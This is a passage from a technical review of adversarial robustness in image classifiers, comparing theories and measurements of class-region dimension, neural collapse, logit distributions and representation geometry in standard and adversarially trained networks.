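This would explain why dimension reduction fails. It deletes the empty directions but leaves the faint, informative ones, which are slow to learn. On this account the classifier relies too little on the faint feature, whereas in the two-Gaussian model a fully trained classifier relies too much on the faint coordinate. The two cases differ in the size of the gap between the classes. In the bird example, the gap along the faint direction is larger than the attack, so the faint feature is robust and relying on it more makes the classifier safer.

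If slow convergence causes the vulnerability, standard training should eventually produce robust networks. Haldar and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST for up to 1,000 epochs, although the loss was near zero after about 10. Accuracy under PGD kept rising, and rose faster with KFAC, a method that adapts the step size to the curvature in each direction. With KFAC, accuracy reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on FashionMNIST for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 0.3. On CIFAR-10, standard training for 4,000 epochs gave about 60% at 8/255, above the 47% they cite for an adversarially trained network.

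These figures need a stronger test, because the main experiments use only PGD. A network trained that long can become so confident that the gradient of its loss rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. AutoAttack would show whether the CIFAR-10 network is robust. Longer training also didn't improve robustness in networks with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales activations during training, so slow convergence can't be the whole reason that standard image networks are vulnerable.

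### Adversarial examples that stay on the manifold

Some adversarial examples don't leave the manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, attribute vulnerability to the geometry of the data manifold. They trained networks to separate two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions and found adversarial examples on the spheres. Each sphere has 499 dimensions, so at any point only one direction leads off the sphere. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres were undersampled, and that adversarial examples exist even when a network classifies the entire manifold correctly.

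Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, studied adversarial examples on and off the manifold in the same networks. They built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts that a program shifts, stretches and rotates, so the manifold is known exactly. For each ordinary adversarial example, they searched for the closest point on the manifold with the same font and letter. That point was almost always the original picture, so the perturbation led almost straight off the manifold. A random perturbation would do nearly the same, since the transformations have only six degrees of freedom and each picture has 784 pixel values.

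One way to find on-manifold adversarial examples is to attack the numbers that generate a picture instead of its pixels. For real images, one study trained a separate generator for each class, so that the altered picture should still belong to its class. These attacks made visible changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

Stutz and colleagues trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images. With more training data, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while ordinary attacks on standard networks succeeded about as often as before. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors found by an attacker's search. Training on these examples improved accuracy on clean images, most of all when the manifold was known exactly. The benefit shrank with poor generators and nearly vanished on FashionMNIST.

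The visible changes that Stutz and colleagues found on the manifold are closer to robust features than to non-robust ones. Their generators have only 10 inputs per class, so they probably miss most of the faint variation where non-robust features would lie.

### What each theory predicts for geometry

The theories' predictions depend on how one removes the non-robust features. Filtering the faint components out of the training pictures flattens the image manifold and adds directions in which the pictures do not vary. By the codimension argument, a standard network trained on such pictures should be no more robust, unless something else limits its response to those directions. Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks have such a limit, and they lost almost no certified accuracy when the faint components were missing.

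Each image in the robustified dataset keeps the faint patterns of its random starting point, so the images aren't flattened. In the features account, these patterns no longer predict the label. In the dimpled manifold model, they thicken the set of training images and force deeper dimples. Both accounts predict the gain in robustness that Ilyas and colleagues found, and both predict a larger gain when the starting images vary more in the faint directions. Random noise varies more in these directions, and starting from it did raise robust accuracy against $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 0.5, although that version also ran ten times as many search steps.

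The features account predicts that a class region grows along the fragile directions that a network learns to ignore. The nearest-neighbour classifier that does well in the codimension argument also has regions that stretch far from the manifold. The dimpled manifold model predicts that adversarial training thickens the region around real pictures but leaves the boundary elsewhere about the same, so the region's overall size should hardly change.

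None of these theories predicts a smaller class region. The region would shrink only if the network lost confidence on inputs far from any photograph, and a network can classify the whole tube around the image manifold correctly without losing that confidence. The codimension argument and the dimpled manifold model concern only the input space, so they make no prediction about the representation manifold.

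## Measuring the set of images a network accepts as a class

Salvatore and colleagues estimated the extent of the class region, the set of images a network accepts as a class, for 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that it was much smaller in the more robust ones. The off-manifold theories give no reason to expect this. The researchers propose that large class regions cause adversarial examples. If the region for "cat" extends in nearly every direction of pixel space, then every image, whether of a dog or a ship, is close to one the network classifies as a cat.

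### Sampling a class region from noise

Salvatore and colleagues find members of a CIFAR-10 class region by gradient ascent:

1. Draw a starting image in which each of the 3,072 values is random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of the class's probability with respect to the pixels.
3. Move the pixels a small step along the gradient, and reset any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
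4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability reaches 90%, and save the image.

The search resembles a PGD attack that starts from random noise and has no limit on the total change. It collected up to a million images from each region of accepted images, and the region's dimension was estimated with the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour method. Networks that mask their gradients were left out, and the search failed for two pairs of network and class.

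| Set of images | Values per image | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 24 |
| Class region, standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Class region, most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | – |
| Class region, standard ImageNet ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – |

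Across the 18 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with lower dimension by both estimates. The participation ratios levelled off as the sample approached a million images. The two-nearest-neighbour estimates kept growing with the logarithm of the sample size, but the networks ranked in the same order at every sample size. On ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues lowered the threshold to 80% and compared networks with at least 70% clean accuracy on nine classes. More robust networks again had lower participation ratios.

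Nearly all the sampled images look like noise, except some from the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced a recognisable deer, dog and horse, from regions with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140. A network with 60.04% produced a recognisable horse and dog, at ratios of 289 and 307. A network with 43.21% produced no recognisable images, and its ratios ran from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Robust accuracy and dimension both vary between networks, but the differences between classes within a single network suggest that recognisable images are associated with low dimension in particular.

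Images sampled from the regions of robust networks are also statistically slightly more like photographs. Samples from a standard network have equal power at all spatial frequencies, like white noise. As robust accuracy rises, power shifts toward low frequencies, which dominate in photographs. However, the main directions of variation in a standard network's region overlap with the principal components of photographs no more than random directions would, and those of the most robust networks overlap only a little more.

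Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a caption, using captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" in place of classes. The images that CLIP confidently matched to a caption looked like noise, and their participation ratio was about 135,000 out of 150,528. The search also found images for a control caption of random letters, and these looked like noise too. The size of the region that CLIP matches to a caption therefore seems to have little to do with what the caption means.

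### What the starting noise contributes

For a standard network, the measured dimension is almost exactly that of the starting noise. If $N$ images consist of $D$ independent random values each, their participation ratio is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1/D + 1/N}.$$

A standard network becomes 90% confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, so the saved images are nearly the same as that noise. The measurements Salvatore and colleagues report are close to those expected from noise alone. A million CIFAR-sized noise images would have an effective dimension of about 3,063, and they report about 3,060. At the ImageNet size, the expected value is about 131,000, and they report over 130,000. The eigenvalues for standard networks form a narrow peak around 0.1, close to the variance of a value drawn evenly between 0 and 1, which is $1/12 \approx 0.083$.

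Almost any noise image lies close to an input that the network classifies as a truck with high confidence. This is a real finding, but it is itself a form of adversarial vulnerability, so the participation ratio of a standard network mostly measures the vulnerability it is meant to explain.

The blog Mind the Manifold, the only direct reply to the paper, reports a search that started from images of a single colour instead of noise. It gave a participation ratio of about 3 and a two-nearest-neighbour estimate of about 13. Three numbers specify a colour, so the ratio again seems to reflect the starting images. The author doesn't believe these low figures either, and offers them as evidence that the estimates depend on the arbitrary choice of starting images. The post is an informal first attempt, but the arithmetic above supports this conclusion for standard networks.

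For robust networks the search has to move much farther, so the samples depend more on the network. Even then, a low participation ratio doesn't mean that the region is thin. Suppose the search leaves the starting noise intact and adds variation with a total variance of 300, spread evenly over 100 directions. The participation ratio would be about 320, but the images would still vary in all 3,072 directions. The ratio of 250 means only that the samples from robust networks differ from one another mainly along a few hundred directions.

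### The ellipsoid argument

To show why a high-dimensional region would be close to any starting image, Salvatore and colleagues replace the region with a filled ellipsoid that extends in $d$ of the $D$ directions of pixel space and has no thickness in the others. The ellipsoid's centre and the starting image are both random points in the cube of allowed pixel values. In each direction, the difference between them has variance $1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6$.

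In the $D-d$ flat directions, the starting image has to cover the whole difference to reach the ellipsoid, which adds $(D-d)/6$ to the squared distance on average. In the other $d$ directions, it lies about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre and only has to reach the surface. If $R$ is the root-mean-square length of the semi-axes, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{distance}^2\right] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \left(\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\right\}\right)^2.$$

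The table uses $D = 3{,}072$ and $R = 15.5$, which is close to the typical distance of 16 between a noise image and the centre of the cube.

| Dimension $d$ | Flat directions | Other directions | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 510 | 0 | 510 |
| 250 | 470 | 0 | 470 |
| 1,500 | 262 | 0 | 262 |
| 3,072 | 0 | 51 | 51 |

In the model, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises. In the 18 networks, it fell from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions to nearly zero for the highest. The model predicts the downward trend but can't produce a value above 512. The sampled images have more extreme pixel values than random ones, which puts them nearer the corners of the cube and could explain the values above that limit.

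An attacker starts from a photograph rather than noise, so Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise and strongly correlated with them. This supports using noise as a stand-in for photographs when measuring distance, but not when measuring dimension.

The distances explain the vulnerability of standard networks better than that of robust ones. A squared distance of 600 is a distance of about 24, while an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 picture a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74. Yet a network with 71.07% robust accuracy still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test pictures under such attacks, counting those it gets wrong without an attack. The attacker only has to make some other class more probable than the correct one, which can happen long before any class reaches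 90% probability. Successful attacks on robust networks therefore need not come near the regions that Salvatore and colleagues measured.

### Dimension, volume and pixel count

Salvatore and colleagues infer from the dimension of the accepted set that a network accepts exponentially more images than a person would. *Mind the Manifold* objects that high dimension does not imply large volume. A web of thin tubes, or a cloud of scattered points, can spread in every direction and come close to every image while filling almost none of the space. The paper guesses that the accepted regions do have a large volume but points out that nobody measured it.

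Some older theory needs only a limit on volume to derive adversarial examples. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, describe a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues about pictures spread through the cube of pixel values. If the region that a classifier assigns to a class fills less than half of the cube, then the chance that a picture of that class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an $\ell_2$ distance of $\varepsilon$, is at least

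$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where $U$ is the peak density of the class. For a class spread evenly over the cube, $U = 1$, and over 99% of its pictures would be vulnerable at $\varepsilon = 1$. Photographs are far more concentrated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the volume a class occupies shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, which makes $U$ so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

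In experiments by Salvatore and colleagues, attacks became easier at higher resolution. This could be due to the number of pixels or to the dimension of the class region. Comparing standard networks can't separate the two explanations, because their measured region dimension is nearly equal to the pixel count. Including robust networks can, because their regions have a lower dimension at the same resolution. Salvatore and colleagues make this argument too, noting that training can change the dimension of a region but not the number of pixels.

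### One confidence threshold for all networks

A fixed threshold affects robust and standard networks differently. On ImageNet, robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of 60% to 70% on images they classify correctly, while standard networks often give 85% or more. An 80% threshold therefore excludes from a robust network's region many of the photographs it classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues also set the threshold above the usual confidence of robust networks.

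Dividing all of a network's class scores by the same constant greater than 1 lowers its confidence without changing its most probable class. Robust accuracy stays the same, but the region where the network's confidence exceeds 90% shrinks and moves farther from most images. Some of the correlation between robust accuracy and dimension could therefore arise because robust networks are less confident. One could test this by rescaling every network's scores to give the same average confidence on real photographs before sampling.

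### Random cutting planes

An earlier paper, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), seems to reach the opposite conclusion, reporting that better and more robust networks have higher-dimensional class regions. Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli co-wrote both papers.

The method relies on a fact about flat spaces. In three dimensions, a random line almost always meets a random plane, but two random lines almost always miss each other. In general, two random flat spaces of dimensions $a$ and $b$ meet if $a + b$ is at least the dimension $D$ of the space around them. One can therefore estimate the dimension of an unknown set from the smallest random flat cut that reliably hits it:

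1. Choose a training picture of a different class, and a random flat subspace of dimension $d$ through it.
2. Search within that subspace, by gradient descent, for the image with the highest probability of the target class.
3. Repeat with ten random cuts at each of many values of $d$, and fit a curve to the probabilities reached.
4. Find the value $d^*$ at which the curve crosses 50%. The estimated dimension is $3{,}072 - d^*$.

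For example, if a cut through the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images needs at least 40 dimensions to meet the region of images the network accepts as a class, the region's estimated dimension is 3,072 − 40 = 3,032. For a standard ResNet-20, this estimate exceeded 3,000 for every CIFAR-10 class.

For curved sets, Fort and colleagues define the effective dimension as the square of the Gaussian width. To find the width, they first project the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting image. The Gaussian width is the average distance this projection reaches in a random direction, multiplied by the length of a random Gaussian vector. For a flat space, the effective dimension equals the ordinary dimension.

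A theorem by Gordon connects the width $w$ to the cuts. The probability that a cut of dimension $d$ misses the region is at least

$$1 - \frac{7}{2}\,e^{-\left(\sqrt{D-d}\,-\,w\right)^2/18}.$$

This bound is above zero only if $\sqrt{D-d}$ exceeds $w$ by about 4.75. Since $\sqrt{3072}$ is about 55.4, the condition fails for any region with an effective dimension above roughly 2,570. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about regions as large as those that Fort and colleagues found. For these, the estimate relies on the analogy with flat spaces and on the smoothness of the measured curves.

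### What raises and lowers the 2022 dimension

The estimated dimension rose as the training set grew from 250 images to all 50,000, and rose again with data augmentation. Wider networks also had higher-dimensional regions, while a network that had memorised randomly shuffled labels had lower-dimensional ones.

To study robustness, Fort and colleagues trained WideResNets of 11 widths, each from 15 random sets of starting weights. They compared $d^*$ with the accuracy lost when they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the test images, and with accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 kinds of damage such as blur and compression. Networks with higher-dimensional regions did better on both. The noise comparison covered only two classes because covering more needed too much computation. Width probably accounts for part of the correlation, since wider networks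 had both larger regions and higher accuracy.

Ensembles did not follow the pattern, because averaging the probabilities of several independently trained networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension of the regions. For small ensembles, $d^*$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. Fort and colleagues explain that the regions of separate networks point in nearly random directions, so few inputs lie in all of them. An averaged probability can pass 50% only where enough of the networks agree. Lower dimension therefore accompanied both the useless networks trained on shuffled labels and the more accurate ensembles.

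### Whether the two studies conflict

| | Fort and colleagues (2022) | Salvatore and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Probability above 50% | Probability above 90%, or 80% on ImageNet |
| Starting images | Training pictures of another class | Uniform noise |
| Estimate | Smallest random cut that reaches the region | Spread of the images that the search finds |
| Networks in the robustness comparison | WideResNets with no adversarial training | 18 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 71% |
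| Kind of robustness | Random noise and image damage | Worst-case $\ell_\infty$ attack |
| More robust networks have | Higher dimension | Lower dimension |

The two conclusions contradict each other as general statements about robust networks, but the measurements are compatible because the studies compared different networks on different kinds of robustness. Resistance to random noise doesn't imply resistance to attack. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves a CIFAR-10 picture an L2 distance of about 2.8, farther than any attack at 8/255 can, yet a standard network can withstand much of that noise while scoring 0% under the attack.

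Effective dimension does not measure how far a picture is from a class region, although adversarial robustness depends on that distance. Projecting onto a sphere removes distance, so a region that is ten times as far away and ten times as wide has the same effective dimension. For example, if a class region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, a random line through a picture on the other side almost always crosses the boundary. This makes $d^*$ 1 and the dimension 3,071, whether the boundary is 0.1 or 10 away. The search in the 2022 method does not limit the length of the change, so it can reach such a region at any distance.

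The participation ratio is insensitive at the other end. Fort and colleagues compared only networks with standard training, which already have participation ratios close to that of pure noise, so differences of a few dozen dimensions in $d^*$ would hardly show up in the participation ratio. Nobody has published both measurements for one set of networks. Running the cutting planes on the 18 networks from 2026 would show whether adversarial training also lowers $d^*$, as ensembling does.

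### Photographs and people as the standard of comparison

Salvatore and colleagues contrast the network's region with photographs, which they treat as the set that people accept as a class. But people also accept many images that aren't photographs. Mind the Manifold points out that a picture of a cat with faint noise added is still a picture of a cat, which by itself gives the human set the full dimension of the pixel space. To raise the participation ratio as well, the paper surrounds the object with strong noise, which raises both estimates to about 250.

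The effect can be much larger. If a cat fills a quarter of the frame in one photograph, replacing the other 2,304 values with different random noise each time produces a set of images that a person would all label "cat", with a participation ratio of about 2,304. The gap between 10 and 3,060 comes from comparing photographs with images found by searching from noise, so it overstates how much the human and machine sets differ in dimension. The network does, however, confidently accept static that no person would call a cat.

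Fort and colleagues give a participation ratio of 260 for the photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, which would put photographs level with the most robust networks of 2026. That figure can't be the usual participation ratio, because they also report that about 98 principal components hold 90% of a class's variance, which means the ratio is at most $98/0.9^2 \approx 121$. The later figure of about 10 fits better with Prach and Lampert's finding that 16 components hold 72% of the variance.

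If lower-dimensional regions also matched human categories better, the most robust networks should agree with people about what belongs to a class. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this on ImageNet in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two adversarially trained networks to favour different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judgments per picture.

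On pictures made so that two networks would disagree, the four networks each agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two networks matches any given human answer. However, no network did much better than the others, although one with human-like categories could have reached about 86%. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17 networks, agreement with people was not significantly correlated with robust accuracy.

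Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training constrains a network's class boundaries only within small distances of real pictures. They didn't measure the dimension of any region, and their 17 networks were all highly ranked for robustness, so a relation with dimension could exist over a wider range of robustness. Their result still counts against treating robust accuracy as a measure of how human-like a class region is.

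### The region as seen from a photograph

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* searches for adversarial directions starting from test images, so it gives a local check that doesn't depend on noise. In directions between the first 50 it found, the distance to the boundary usually grew smoothly and slowly, so the boundary stays close throughout a continuous subspace. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and made it less curved.

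The other classes found near an image fit the 2026 account less well. If every class region came close to every image in a standard network, the 50 directions should turn up many different classes. But in most cases the adversarially trained network had more classes, in a more even mixture. Its average entropy, which is higher when the classes are more varied, was 1.70, compared with 1.52 for the standard network. This is only weak evidence against the account, because the search looks for the nearest boundary of any class, so one class that is always slightly closer could hide the others.

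### From robust networks to removed features

Salvatore and colleagues see their result as evidence against non-robust features as the sole cause of vulnerability. They think that merely ignoring certain features would not explain why a robust network's whole class region shrinks. The earlier comparison of theories supports part of this, since a network's class region can extend without limit along any direction the network ignores. But besides changing which features a network uses, adversarial training also lowers confidence and flattens the boundary, and either change could shrink the region where confidence is above 90%.

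The evidence across networks is also correlational, because Salvatore and colleagues didn't train any network to have a lower-dimensional class region and then test whether it became more robust. The 18 networks come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, and differ in architecture, training method and training data. Some were trained on synthetic pictures from diffusion models, and this extra data could shrink a class region by showing the network more of what the class looks like.

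They also did not remove non-robust features while holding everything else fixed. The robustified and non-robust datasets of Ilyas and colleagues would allow a closer test. Researchers could train the same architecture in the standard way on each dataset and on the original pictures, match the networks' confidence on photographs, and sample their class regions from the same starting images. If the network trained on robustified pictures had the smallest region, that would link the shrinkage to the data. If its region were as large as a standard network's despite its better robust accuracy, the small regions reported in 2026 would more likely result from adversarial training itself.

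## Measuring the shape of internal representations

A representation manifold is the cloud of activations that images of one class produce in a layer, whereas the class regions in the previous section are sets of inputs. Training one architecture on the original, robustified and non-robust datasets, as proposed for class regions, would also show how non-robust features affect this cloud. No published study appears to have compared activations in this way. Existing studies compare standard networks with adversarially trained or otherwise regularised ones, so they can't separate the loss of non-robust features from the other effects of robust training.

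### How many classes a layer can separate

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather et al., 2021) compares standard and robust networks by manifold capacity, which measures how easily a flat boundary can separate the classes in a layer. Suppose a layer has $N$ units and there are $P$ classes, each a cloud of points. Each cloud is randomly labeled $+1$ or $-1$. A flat boundary between the positive and negative clouds almost always exists when there are few clouds, and almost never when there are many. The capacity is the ratio $P/N$ at which the boundary stops existing. If every cloud is a single point, the capacity is 2, so a layer of 100 units can separate about 200 points. Larger clouds are harder to separate, so they lower the capacity.

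Capacity depends on the clouds' radius (their size relative to the distance between them), their dimension, and how similar the directions of their centres are. This dimension counts only the directions that affect where the boundary can go, so it differs from both the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour dimension. Dapello and colleagues define the width as the radius times the square root of the dimension. A smaller width doesn't show that the dimension is lower, because a radius of 1 with dimension 4 and a radius of 0.5 with dimension 16 both give a width of 2.

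One experiment compared four networks on 50 images from each of 50 ImageNet classes: a standard ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 trained adversarially with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 4/255, and two networks with a noisy first stage modelled on primate visual cortex. PGD attacks of size 1/1020 and 1/255 widened the clouds of activations for each class in the penultimate layer and made the directions of their centres more similar. Both changes were smallest in the adversarially trained network.

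Capacity in that layer rose and fell with accuracy across the networks and attack sizes. The result is therefore largely a geometric description of the fact that a robust network loses less accuracy under attack. The same relation suggests that an adversarially trained network with lower clean accuracy also has a lower capacity for clean images.

In a further experiment, Dapello and colleagues perturbed each of 100 images 50 times within an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 and measured the width of each image's cloud of representations at each layer. The clouds widened with depth in the standard network but stayed about the same width in the adversarially trained one. The width was also stable in two networks adversarially trained with other norms. Results were similar for random perturbations, so the difference between networks doesn't depend on using attacks designed for each one.

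The networks with noisy first stages also resist attacks better than a standard network, but they widen this cloud. Their noise spreads the activations of an unmodified image so widely that a small perturbation moves them no farther than the noise already does. A narrow cloud around each image is therefore not the only way to achieve robustness.

### Classes that contract to points

Neural collapse is the tendency of penultimate-layer activations to contract, late in training, until each class is nearly a single point. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020. The class centres also become equally distant from their common average and separated by equal angles around it. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centres approaches $-1/(C-1)$, so the centres of ten classes end up about 96° apart.

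This arrangement fixes the rank of the activations, the number of directions they occupy. Ten class centres span only nine directions when measured from their average. If collapse is complete and the classes are equally common, the participation ratio for all images together is 9, however many units the layer has.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained two convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, long enough to fit the training set completely. In standard networks, the activations of clean training images collapsed into a tight cluster around each class's centre. An adversarial attack with a perturbation size of 8/255 moved an image's activations out of its own class and close to the direction of another class's centre, and the network then predicted that class. Magai and Ayzenberg (2022), in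 *Topology and geometry of data manifold in deep learning*, earlier saw a related pattern in a standard network, where the activations of adversarial examples formed denser clusters as the attack became more successful.

Adversarially trained networks collapsed too. Clean and attacked training images converged to the same arrangement of class centres, although the attacked images stayed more spread out around them. TRADES, another robust training method, minimises the ordinary loss on clean images plus a penalty for any difference between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed copies. Both parts of its loss approached zero, but the classes remained about ten times less collapsed than after adversarial training, and the angles between their centres did not become equal. Both methods produce robust networks but had opposite effects on rank and collapse, so robustness doesn't require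 collapse.

Su and colleagues also measured the spread within classes at every layer. It shrank steadily with depth in both standard and adversarially trained networks, but more slowly in the adversarially trained ones. At a given middle layer, the adversarially trained network's classes were therefore less compact, relative to the distances between them, than the standard network's.

In the early layers of standard networks, attacked images were as tightly clustered as clean ones. A classifier that assigned each image to the nearest class centre in one of these layers classified about 40% of attacked images correctly. The attack targeted the network's final output, not this classifier, so this figure isn't comparable to robust accuracy.

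These results on collapse all concern training images. Su and colleagues found that collapse fails on test images in standard networks, and fails more severely in adversarially trained ones, so the tidy geometry of a fully trained robust network partly reflects memorisation of its training set.

### Looser classes and smaller scores

Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, found a similar loosening in a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. The measure is the average distance between two images of the same class divided by the average distance between two class centres, both computed on activations. A value above 1 means images of the same class are, on average, farther apart than class centres.

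| Training | Distance within classes ÷ distance between centres | Sensitivity to pixel changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.093 | 34.58 |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 1.353 | 2.99 |
| Matching activations of noisy copies | 0.904 | 8.08 |

The sensitivity is the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each activation changes when each pixel changes. Adversarial training cut sensitivity more than tenfold, but the activations within each class became more loosely clustered. Lower accuracy doesn't explain the looser clustering, because linear classifiers on the two networks' activations were almost equally accurate (68.2% and 67.3%). The third row shows Rajput's own method, which penalises differences between a network's activations for an image and for a copy with random noise added.

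Rajput proposes that PGD suppresses sensitivity in the direction of the attack and leaves the remainder concentrated in other directions. The proof covers only a linear model with Gaussian data, and the transformer results are consistent with its prediction. The sensitivity figures also depend on scale. Halving all of a network's activations halves their Jacobian, but doubling the final layer's weights then restores the original output. The ratio of distances does not depend on scale, so it is better evidence about shape.

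*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compares the logits of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way and adversarially. Logits are the class scores that a network converts into probabilities. The standard networks were 94.5% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under attack, while the adversarially trained networks were 74.0% and 41.5% accurate. The adversarially trained networks had smaller top logits and smaller gaps between the top logit and the runner-up.

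A smaller gap should make an answer easier to flip, and within one adversarially trained network, images with large gaps were much more likely to survive an attack. Comparisons between networks also depend on sensitivity, meaning how fast the gap shrinks as the image changes. Suppose one network has a gap of 10 that shrinks by 100 for each unit of $\ell_2$ distance the image moves, and another has a gap of 2 that shrinks by 2 per unit. If the rates stay constant, an attacker needs a perturbation of 0.1 to close the first gap and 1 to close the second.

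The scores of adversarially trained networks also varied more among images of the same class, which fits the looser classes in Rajput's transformer. Late in adversarial training, the top scores grew large on training images but stayed mostly small on test images. Su and colleagues found the same split between training and test images for collapse.

Seguin and colleagues then trained new networks on clean images to reproduce an adversarially trained network's logits, and the new networks became partly robust. Scrambling the scores of the less likely classes weakened or removed this robustness. Like training on the robustified dataset, this procedure passes on what a robust network has learned without attacking the new network during training. Measuring the new networks' activations would help show which effects come from learning from a robust network and which come from training under attack.

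### Dimension from layer to layer

The earliest comparison of dimension, in *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017), is now mostly of historical interest because it predates the routine use of strong attacks. The paper constrained each layer so that it could not amplify a change in its input, by keeping the rows of every weight matrix close to perpendicular and of length 1. It measured dimension as the number of principal directions needed to cover 99% of the activations' variation, for all images together and for each class separately. The networks had four hidden layers of 2,048 units and were trained to classify CIFAR-10. The table gives the number of directions as a percentage of 2,048.

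| Hidden layer | Standard: all images / one class | Adversarial: all images / one class | Parseval: all images / one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6% / 34.7% | 73.6% / 34.7% | 89.0% / 38.4% |
| 2 | 1.5% / 1.3% | 1.5% / 1.3% | 82.6% / 38.2% |
| 3 | 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.4% / 0.4% | 81.9% / 30.6% |
| 4 | 0.5% / 0.4% | 0.4% / 0.4% | 56.0% / 19.3% |

In the last layer, the standard network used about 10 directions for all images and the Parseval network used about 1,150. In the Parseval network, each class used about a third as many directions as the whole dataset, and Cisse and colleagues suggest this makes the classes easier to tell apart. The adversarially trained network's results were almost identical to the standard network's.

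On these fully connected networks, the Parseval constraint protected against attack about as well as adversarial training did, yet the two methods produced last-layer dimensions that differed by a factor of more than 100. The attacks took a single gradient step in both training and testing, and stronger attacks might have ranked the networks differently. The high dimension of Parseval networks also follows largely from their construction. Their weight matrices have nearly perpendicular rows of equal length, which pass on variation in many directions, whereas standard training with a penalty on large weights tends to produce matrices that suppress most directions.

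Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, found the opposite association in early layers, where more robust networks had lower dimension. To get a range of networks to compare, they added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised high class selectivity. If a unit's average activation is 3 for the class that activates it most and 1 for all the others, its selectivity is $(3-1)/(3+1) = 0.5$.

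The main experiments used a ResNet-18 and Tiny-ImageNet. Networks with higher selectivity withstood adversarial attacks better and had lower-dimensional activations in roughly the first half of the network. The measure of dimension was the number of principal components needed to cover 95% of the variance, and a non-linear estimate of intrinsic dimension gave a similar picture. The experiments also measured the dimension of the changes that attacks caused, found by subtracting the activations for clean images from those for attacked images. These changes were higher-dimensional in networks with low selectivity. In early layers, they were also higher-dimensional than the changes caused by ordinary image damage.

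The relation reversed for blur, noise and similar damage. Networks with low selectivity and high early-layer dimension did better, with average accuracy on damaged images rising from 13.5% to 17%. Class regions show a similar split between resistance to damage and resistance to attack, but those measurements concern inputs rather than internal representations.

Leavitt and Morcos found that adversarial training raises selectivity in proportion to the strength of the training attack. If selectivity affected dimension in the same way in adversarially trained networks, their early layers would have lower dimension, but Leavitt and Morcos compared dimension only across networks with different selectivity settings. They also cite earlier studies, which found that adversarial training lowered the rank of weights and representations and that forcing a low rank improved robustness. The Parseval networks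 are a counterexample to any claim that robustness requires low rank.

### Using dimension to decide where to attack

In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) used the intrinsic dimension of each layer to design a form of adversarial training that takes less compute. They estimated the dimension of each layer's activations with the two-nearest-neighbour method and divided it by the number of units in the layer. When this ratio is low, the activations leave most directions unused, so a perturbation of that layer is likely to move them outside the set they normally occupy. They expect training against such perturbations to improve robustness, so they attack the layer with the lowest ratio.

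In image classifiers this is the first layer, so the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training. Dividing by the number of units affects this result. In convolutional networks, the estimated dimension rises and then falls with depth, but the dimension per unit keeps rising because the layers shrink.

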